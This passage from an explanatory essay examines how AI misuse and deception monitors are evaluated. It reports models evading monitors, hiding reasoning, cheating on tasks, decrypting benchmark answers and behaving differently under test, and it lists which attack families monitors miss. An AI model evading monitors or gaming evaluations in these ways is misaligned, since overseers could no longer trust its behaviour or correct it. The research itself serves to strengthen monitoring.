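Probes also transferred between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods much better in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in the chat versions made by training them further. A probe may therefore need retesting whenever developers retrain the model it monitors, even if the kinds of lie stay the same.

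Another approach is to restrict what the probe can learn. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) records a model's activations while it plays various harmless and harmful characters, then finds the few directions in which those activations differ most. Probes that used only those directions transferred better between datasets than probes trained on the full activations. One plausible reason is that a probe with fewer inputs is less likely to learn quirks of its training dataset.

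*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) retested eight earlier probes, including the one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, on a model playing characters who assert false things. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training data. One was trained on simple true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations, each also included in negated form so that the word "not" could not give away the label. The paper points out that several probes presented as deception detectors have instead learned to detect false statements. It also reports spurious correlations, as well as failures on role-play, where the labels themselves become doubtful.

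### Uncertain labels

A photograph was either altered or not, even if nobody can now find out which, but whether a language model has deceived someone depends on what it believed and was trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the confidently labelled examples they need to test a deception detector. Their paper is about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome.

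If developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may respond to the name by reflex, with no aim of misleading her. A detector that works on this model might not work on one that plans its deception, or vice versa.

Role-play creates a similar doubt. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security incident from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as if writing fiction. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene was real. They have the same doubt about the insider trading test, where the model plays a bot with an elaborate invented background.

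Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was mistaken but not a lie.

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, tries to avoid the question of intent by testing for lies, which it defines as statements the model believes to be false. Belief is still hard to establish. An early version of one of its datasets contained multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, with a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon. A wrong answer counted as deceptive if the model normally got the question right. When Smith and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 27B, it often chose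 a wrong answer and then openly explained that it had done so to obstruct the user, which is closer to refusal than deception. The dataset has since been revised, and the models its makers tested may have behaved differently from Gemma.

Doubtful labels can cause a worse detector to rank above a better one. Suppose 100 replies are labelled "deceptive", but 40 of them are only role-play. A perfect detector of deception would flag the other 60, and its benchmark score would show that it missed 40%. A detector that responded to some feature common to all 100 would appear to catch every one. This can happen even when a benchmark has none of the usual forensic faults, and splitting the data more carefully or moving the threshold would not fix it.

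According to Smith and colleagues, a deception probe trained on simple lies might work well on strategic ones, but nobody can currently demonstrate it. They see some promise in studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says, although real cases of this are often hard to interpret too.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Requests are easier to label because specialists can read them and judge what they ask for. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on the results for the monitors it now runs on public versions of Gemini, its language model.

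The team took precautions that many forensic benchmarks lack. No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the team chose thresholds on the validation data. Every test set also differs in some way from the training and validation data. For example, the training prompts for ordinary harmless traffic come from one Google product and the test prompts from another.

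They also guarded against the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found. Cybersecurity experts collected harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as questions about how a famous data breach happened, and the team included some of these in the training data. The probe the team selected for further study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of the harmless security questions and 91.4% of short attack requests. A probe that recognised only the topic would have flagged most of the security questions too.

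The main failure came from length. The attack requests in the training data were under 10,000 tokens long, while users can give Gemini prompts of about a million. A standard linear probe scores each token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) × sum over all n tokens of w · x

Here *x* is a token's activations and *w* is the probe's list of weights. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request each score 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is (50 − 10)/20 = 2, which is positive. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, so the probe does not flag the prompt even though the harmful request is unchanged.

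The selected probe avoids this dilution by calculating a weighted average for each run of ten neighbouring tokens and taking the highest. The attention probe averages over the whole prompt, but gives more weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as important. The table compares the selected probe with other classifiers.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
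|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The two linear probes learn their weights in the same way and differ only in how they combine the token scores. Changing how the scores are combined cut the share of missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the first probe had learned a usable cue and the attacks were not an unfamiliar kind. The failure is closest to a threshold problem because the first probe's final score depended on prompt length, although no single threshold could have worked for both short and long prompts.

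Taking the highest score has its own cost, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a false alarm. Suppose each token has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the monitor by accident. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would do so about 0.1% of the time. For 900,000 tokens, if the chances are independent, the figure is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 = 59%

One design that used the highest single-token scores flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe first averages over ten tokens, which reduces the effect of isolated high scores.

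A summary figure can hide an almost complete failure. The team combined all the errors into one weighted score, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and false alarms would otherwise outnumber the correct ones. The averaging linear probe missed nearly every long attack, yet its weighted error was 6.18%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe.

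Training on long prompts also worked, giving the attention probe a weighted error of 2.38%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The better design achieved almost the same result using only short training prompts. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes harmful, even though its training data included such conversations. The validation data included none, so the threshold may have been poorly suited to them. The harmless conversations give only a rough measure of false alarms, since the published percentages imply there were just 61.

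The choice of probe design affected test error far more than the random starting point did. The team trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, which typically lowered the weighted test error by 0.3 percentage points. Moving from the averaging linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points. The team also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. This search closed about half the gap between the attention probe and the best possible performance. But the gains on the test data were smaller than the validation results had suggested, probably because some designs had scored well on the validation data by chance.

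The paper says one version of its new probe design outperformed all the language models it tested as classifiers, but its main table shows a weighted error of 2.50% for that version, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either alone. The probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini. The size of the gain is uncertain because the margin of error is wide and the team made the comparison by trying a range of thresholds on the test data. The researchers also say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

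### Models that read reasoning and actions

Researchers testing a language model that monitors another sometimes label the monitored model's behaviour from its written reasoning. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models but warn that it can make a test circular. Suppose a model deceives its user 100 times and writes down its intention in 70 of those cases. Labels taken from the reasoning would count the other 30 as honest. A monitor that searched the reasoning for stated intentions would then appear to catch every deception, though it had caught only 70%. The audio labels in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* had a similar weakness, because they were based partly on the output of commercial detectors.

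The missing cases matter more if models need to write down less of their reasoning. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 AISI report based partly on 25 expert interviews, described how oversight could deteriorate as AI advances. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

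The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In a simulated test with a monitor that saw only actions, recent models went undetected more often than earlier ones.

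These tests measure what models can do, not how often a model in ordinary use leaves something important out of its reasoning. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figures for that. The tests also don't reveal a shortcut, leakage or a bad threshold in any particular monitor. The problem is closer to recompressing a forged image, which makes the trace of the forgery fainter. A monitor could have passed a fair test on last year's models and still miss the same misbehaviour in a newer model that writes less of it down.

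OpenAI expects the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey G. Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reasoned better without written steps when they were better at predicting text or when their design was changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how easily people can monitor a model, but they still conclude that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

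AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. The institute still treats monitors as a core safeguard, because developers cannot guarantee that their models will behave as intended.

Anthropic has responded by working more on monitors that read internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and expects monitors that rely on a model's text to become less reliable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these reliable enough to be a primary defence. Testing them is difficult for the reason Smith and colleagues give: there is little evidence for labelling a thought that a model never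 writes down.

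## Testing a monitor on misbehaviour it was not built for

Developers cannot test a monitor on a kind of misbehaviour that has not appeared yet, but they can leave some known kinds out of its training and see whether it catches them, much as forensic researchers do with cross-generator tests. Each fault those researchers found in their own benchmarks suggests a check for monitors.

| Fault | Example from forensics | Check for a monitor |
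|---|---|---|
| Accidental labels | JPEG photographs and PNG fakes | Give harmful and harmless items the same format and range of lengths |
| A test that needs no skill | The length of the opening silence predicts the label | Run a crude program that ought to fail |
| Leakage | Frames from one video in both training and test sets | Keep everything from one source on the same side of the split |
| Only familiar fakes | A detector trained on ProGAN misses diffusion images | Hold out a whole attack family, meaning all the attacks produced by one method |
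| Tuning to the test | The top three public entries in Facebook's contest fell out of the top five | Use a hidden set that other people collected |
| A flattering measure | A high AUC, but few fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate | Fix the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, then count the attacks caught |

### Cues that have nothing to do with harm

A crude program might use only a prompt's word count and punctuation. On a balanced test, it should be right about half the time. If it does much better, something other than harm predicts the label.

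Matching is harder for text than for images because writing style has no quality factor that researchers can set to the same value. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran into this problem in *BELLS-O*, which benchmarks 33 monitors. In the first run, a small model from Mistral won by a wide margin, catching about 97% of the 1,100 harmful requests. The team had used another Mistral model to write 380 of them.

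They then had a model from outside the comparison rewrite those 380 requests. The small model's score fell to 94%, while no other monitor's score changed much. If the rewriting had just made the requests harder to recognise, the other monitors should have done worse too. The small model had probably benefited from sharing a style with the model that originally wrote the requests.

### Splitting by source

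*When Benchmarks Lie* measures how much the results of prompt-attack detection change when the data are split by source instead of at random. It used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained linear probes on the activations of four language models. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 when each dataset was held out of training in turn. Across the four models, the AUC was between 0.080 and 0.165 lower with the split by source.

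The table shows the Llama probe's accuracy on the six datasets that have official test sets. The two columns use partly different prompts.

| Dataset | New prompts from a familiar dataset | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

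The Enron dataset contains only harmless business emails, so every email the probe flagged was a false alarm. The probe flagged 0.8% of the emails when it had trained on others from the same archive, and 17.4% when it had not. A company that tested only with a random split, which puts emails from the same archive in both the training and test sets, could therefore badly underestimate its false alarm rate.

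A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, using the model's internal features. Knowing the dataset is a powerful shortcut, because 11 of the 17 datasets in the held-out tests (two of the original 18 were merged) contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.001, though other features may carry the same information. The paper does not claim that shortcuts cause the whole gap. None of seven standard remedies gained more than 0.7 percentage points.

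### Holding out a family

Suppose a company has 1,000 attacks on its chatbot, 200 from each of five families. It sets the monitor's threshold so that 1% of ordinary requests raise an alarm. On a random split, the monitor catches 97% of the test attacks. The company then trains the monitor five more times, leaving out a different family each time and testing on that family at the same false positive rate.

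| Family held out | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 95% |
| False claims of authority | 90% |
| Translation into a rare language | 60% |
| Encoded text | 35% |
| Requests spread over several messages | 20% |
| Mean | 60% |

The 97% measures how well the monitor catches further attacks of the kinds it was trained on, while the 60% better indicates how well it would catch a new kind. Some of the difference may come from training on fewer attacks. The company could check this by removing 200 attacks at random instead of a whole family, as Harraq and Aldwairi did with celebrity videos.

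Even the mean catch rate overstates the monitor's performance if attackers can choose their method. Once they notice that spreading a request over several messages works four times out of five, most will do that, and the catch rate will drop towards 20%.

A monitor's miss rate also depends on how researchers generate the attacks. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method.

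### Why many examples do not replace many families

Suppose the monitor had caught all five held-out families. Let *m* be the share of all families that it would miss. If the five were a random draw from a large pool, the chance of catching all of them would be:

(1 − m)⁵

The 95% upper bound on *m* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%

The monitor could therefore have a perfect record on the company's five families and still miss nearly half of the others. Collecting 10,000 attacks from each family would measure the miss rate for those five very precisely, but the company can lower the 45% bound only by testing more families.

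| Families held out, all caught | Upper bound on the share of families missed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

The bound also depends on new families resembling a random draw from the same pool. They may not, since attackers look for methods that existing monitors miss, and a company can hold out only the methods it knows about.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. With each of four attack families held out in turn, the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks on average and raised no false alarms. But with only four families tested, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of new families it would fail on is still 53%. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, so the detector could have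 learned to recognise that pool and flag everything else. Holding out a source of harmless prompts as well would rule this out.

Kramár and colleagues' results for Gemini varied much more. They kept very long prompts and two kinds of disguised attack out of both training and validation. One kind used published jailbreaks, which are ways of altering a request to get it past a model's safeguards. For the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story.

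| Attacks missed | In training? | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, undisguised | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Published jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as stories | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe detected the jailbreaks more easily than the undisguised attacks it was trained on, while the averaging probe missed most of the jailbreaks. How hard a family of attacks is to detect therefore depends on the monitor, so a result for one monitor may not hold for another, even when both use the same model's activations.

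### BELLS and its successors

*BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposes a benchmark with a category of tests for failures that a monitor's developers did not anticipate. Independent groups would keep some of these tests private and run them for the developers. The researchers had built only one test at the time. It belonged to a different category and involved an AI agent playing text adventure games.

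*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) applied the idea to a comparison of commercial monitors. The tests varied how harmful a request was and how elaborately an attacker had disguised it. General-purpose language models that were simply asked whether a request was harmful did better than the commercial monitors.

The 2026 version by Waibl and colleagues gives a more mixed picture. On undisguised requests, the best specialised monitors now catch as many harmful ones as the best general models and typically answer about five times faster. They do much worse on jailbreaks, because they tend to react to the disguise. When the team put harmless requests inside jailbreaks, the median specialised monitor flagged 50.4% of them, compared with 14.2% for the general models. These are the average results for four of the monitors:

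| Monitor | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests in jailbreaks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% |

Lakera Guard caught the most attacks, but its balanced accuracy was only 56.7%. A company that wants to block every disguised request, whatever its content, might not count flags on harmless ones as errors.

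The benchmark also includes attacks in which the attacker draws words with keyboard characters ("ASCII art"), which Dorn and colleagues had suggested for their tests of new failures. Two years later, 17 of the 19 monitors tested on jailbreaks still caught fewer than half of these attacks. The other two also flagged most of the harmless requests written this way.

A commercial monitor may have been trained on any of the 13 jailbreak techniques in BELLS-O, so the benchmark does not strictly hold out jailbreak families. Its datasets are also no longer hidden, because the team has released them to approved users. Its advantage is that none of the researchers sells monitors.

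### Ordinary traffic

False alarms on ordinary requests are hard for outsiders to measure. In BELLS-O, the leading specialised monitor for undisguised requests caught 94.9% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. With so few harmless requests, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. BELLS-O ran the test five times, but reusing the same 300 requests does not lower this limit. It also excluded borderline requests, which are more likely to cause false alarms.

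OpenAI points out that developers usually cannot share private conversations with outside evaluators, which makes it hard to use the obvious solution of testing on real traffic. Instead, the developer could set the threshold on its own recent traffic, and an outside group could then run the unchanged monitor on attacks the developer had never seen. Someone would still have to check the developer's count of false alarms, and some of the flagged traffic would be genuine misuse.

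### Labels are harder to establish

A forensic team that runs a generator knows which files are fake, but a team can stage misbehaviour without knowing what the model intended. In the adventure games in BELLS, for example, the label records whether the BELLS team told the agent to behave unethically. Some games offer few harmless choices, so an agent with good instructions may still do harm.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to hide information without being told to. The model summarised loan applications, and its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which avoided the penalty. It may have planned this, or it may just have picked up a habit of using harsher words for some nationalities.

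One suggested test is to change the situation slightly and see whether the behaviour changes with it. If a model misleads people only when it has reason to think they will believe it, it is more likely to be acting on a plan than out of habit. This testing puts the defender at a disadvantage because each case needs a separate investigation, whereas a forensic team can label thousands of generated images at once.

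### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a forged image, which is the same file in a benchmark as on a website, a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This also makes the defender's task harder, because the monitor may face behaviour in deployment that never occurred in testing.

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an extreme case. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

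Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model's guess about a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it knows it is being tested.

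A small experiment on a newer model fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that the task was a test and what the test measured. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work tentative.

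According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the company linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, so readers cannot correct the audit results for their effect.

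Other evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

A model's recognition of tests can also give its monitor a shortcut. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use in all six models it examined, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. The probe may have responded to the prompts' style rather than to anything like a belief about being tested. Either way, if all of a monitor's harmful examples come from staged tests and all its harmless ones from real users, it could learn to detect staging instead of harm. Adding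 staged situations in which the model behaves well would remove that cue.

### What developers can do that forensic analysts cannot

An AI developer can read, and sometimes change, the activations of the model it monitors, whereas someone checking a video from an unknown generator has only the file. In one experiment described in the same review, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This access helps the defender, but a monitor built on one model's activations may not work on another's. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in the held-out InjecAgent dataset, while the probe for Qwen 3.5 2B detected none.

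Developers can also retrain a monitor after an incident, or stop using the model. In an account of safeguards for long-running agents, OpenAI says it paused internal use of a new model after several incidents. The company built new tests from the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions as well as single ones. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. A team that retrains a monitor on past incidents should hold some out, or the new tests will measure only whether the monitor recognises incidents it has already seen.

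Finally, a monitor is usually one safeguard among several, which helps if the others catch what it misses. On the attacks rewritten as stories, Kramár and colleagues' selected probe missed 42.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. If a system blocked every prompt that either of them flagged, and their misses were independent, it would miss:

0.425 × 0.207 = 8.8%

If Gemini's misses were all among the probe's, the system would miss 20.7%, the same as Gemini alone. Two monitors that learned from similar examples may well fail on the same new family. AISI notes that developers use AI monitors alongside traditional security, which can fail in different ways. For example, a rule that cuts an agent off from the internet does not depend on recognising the attack.
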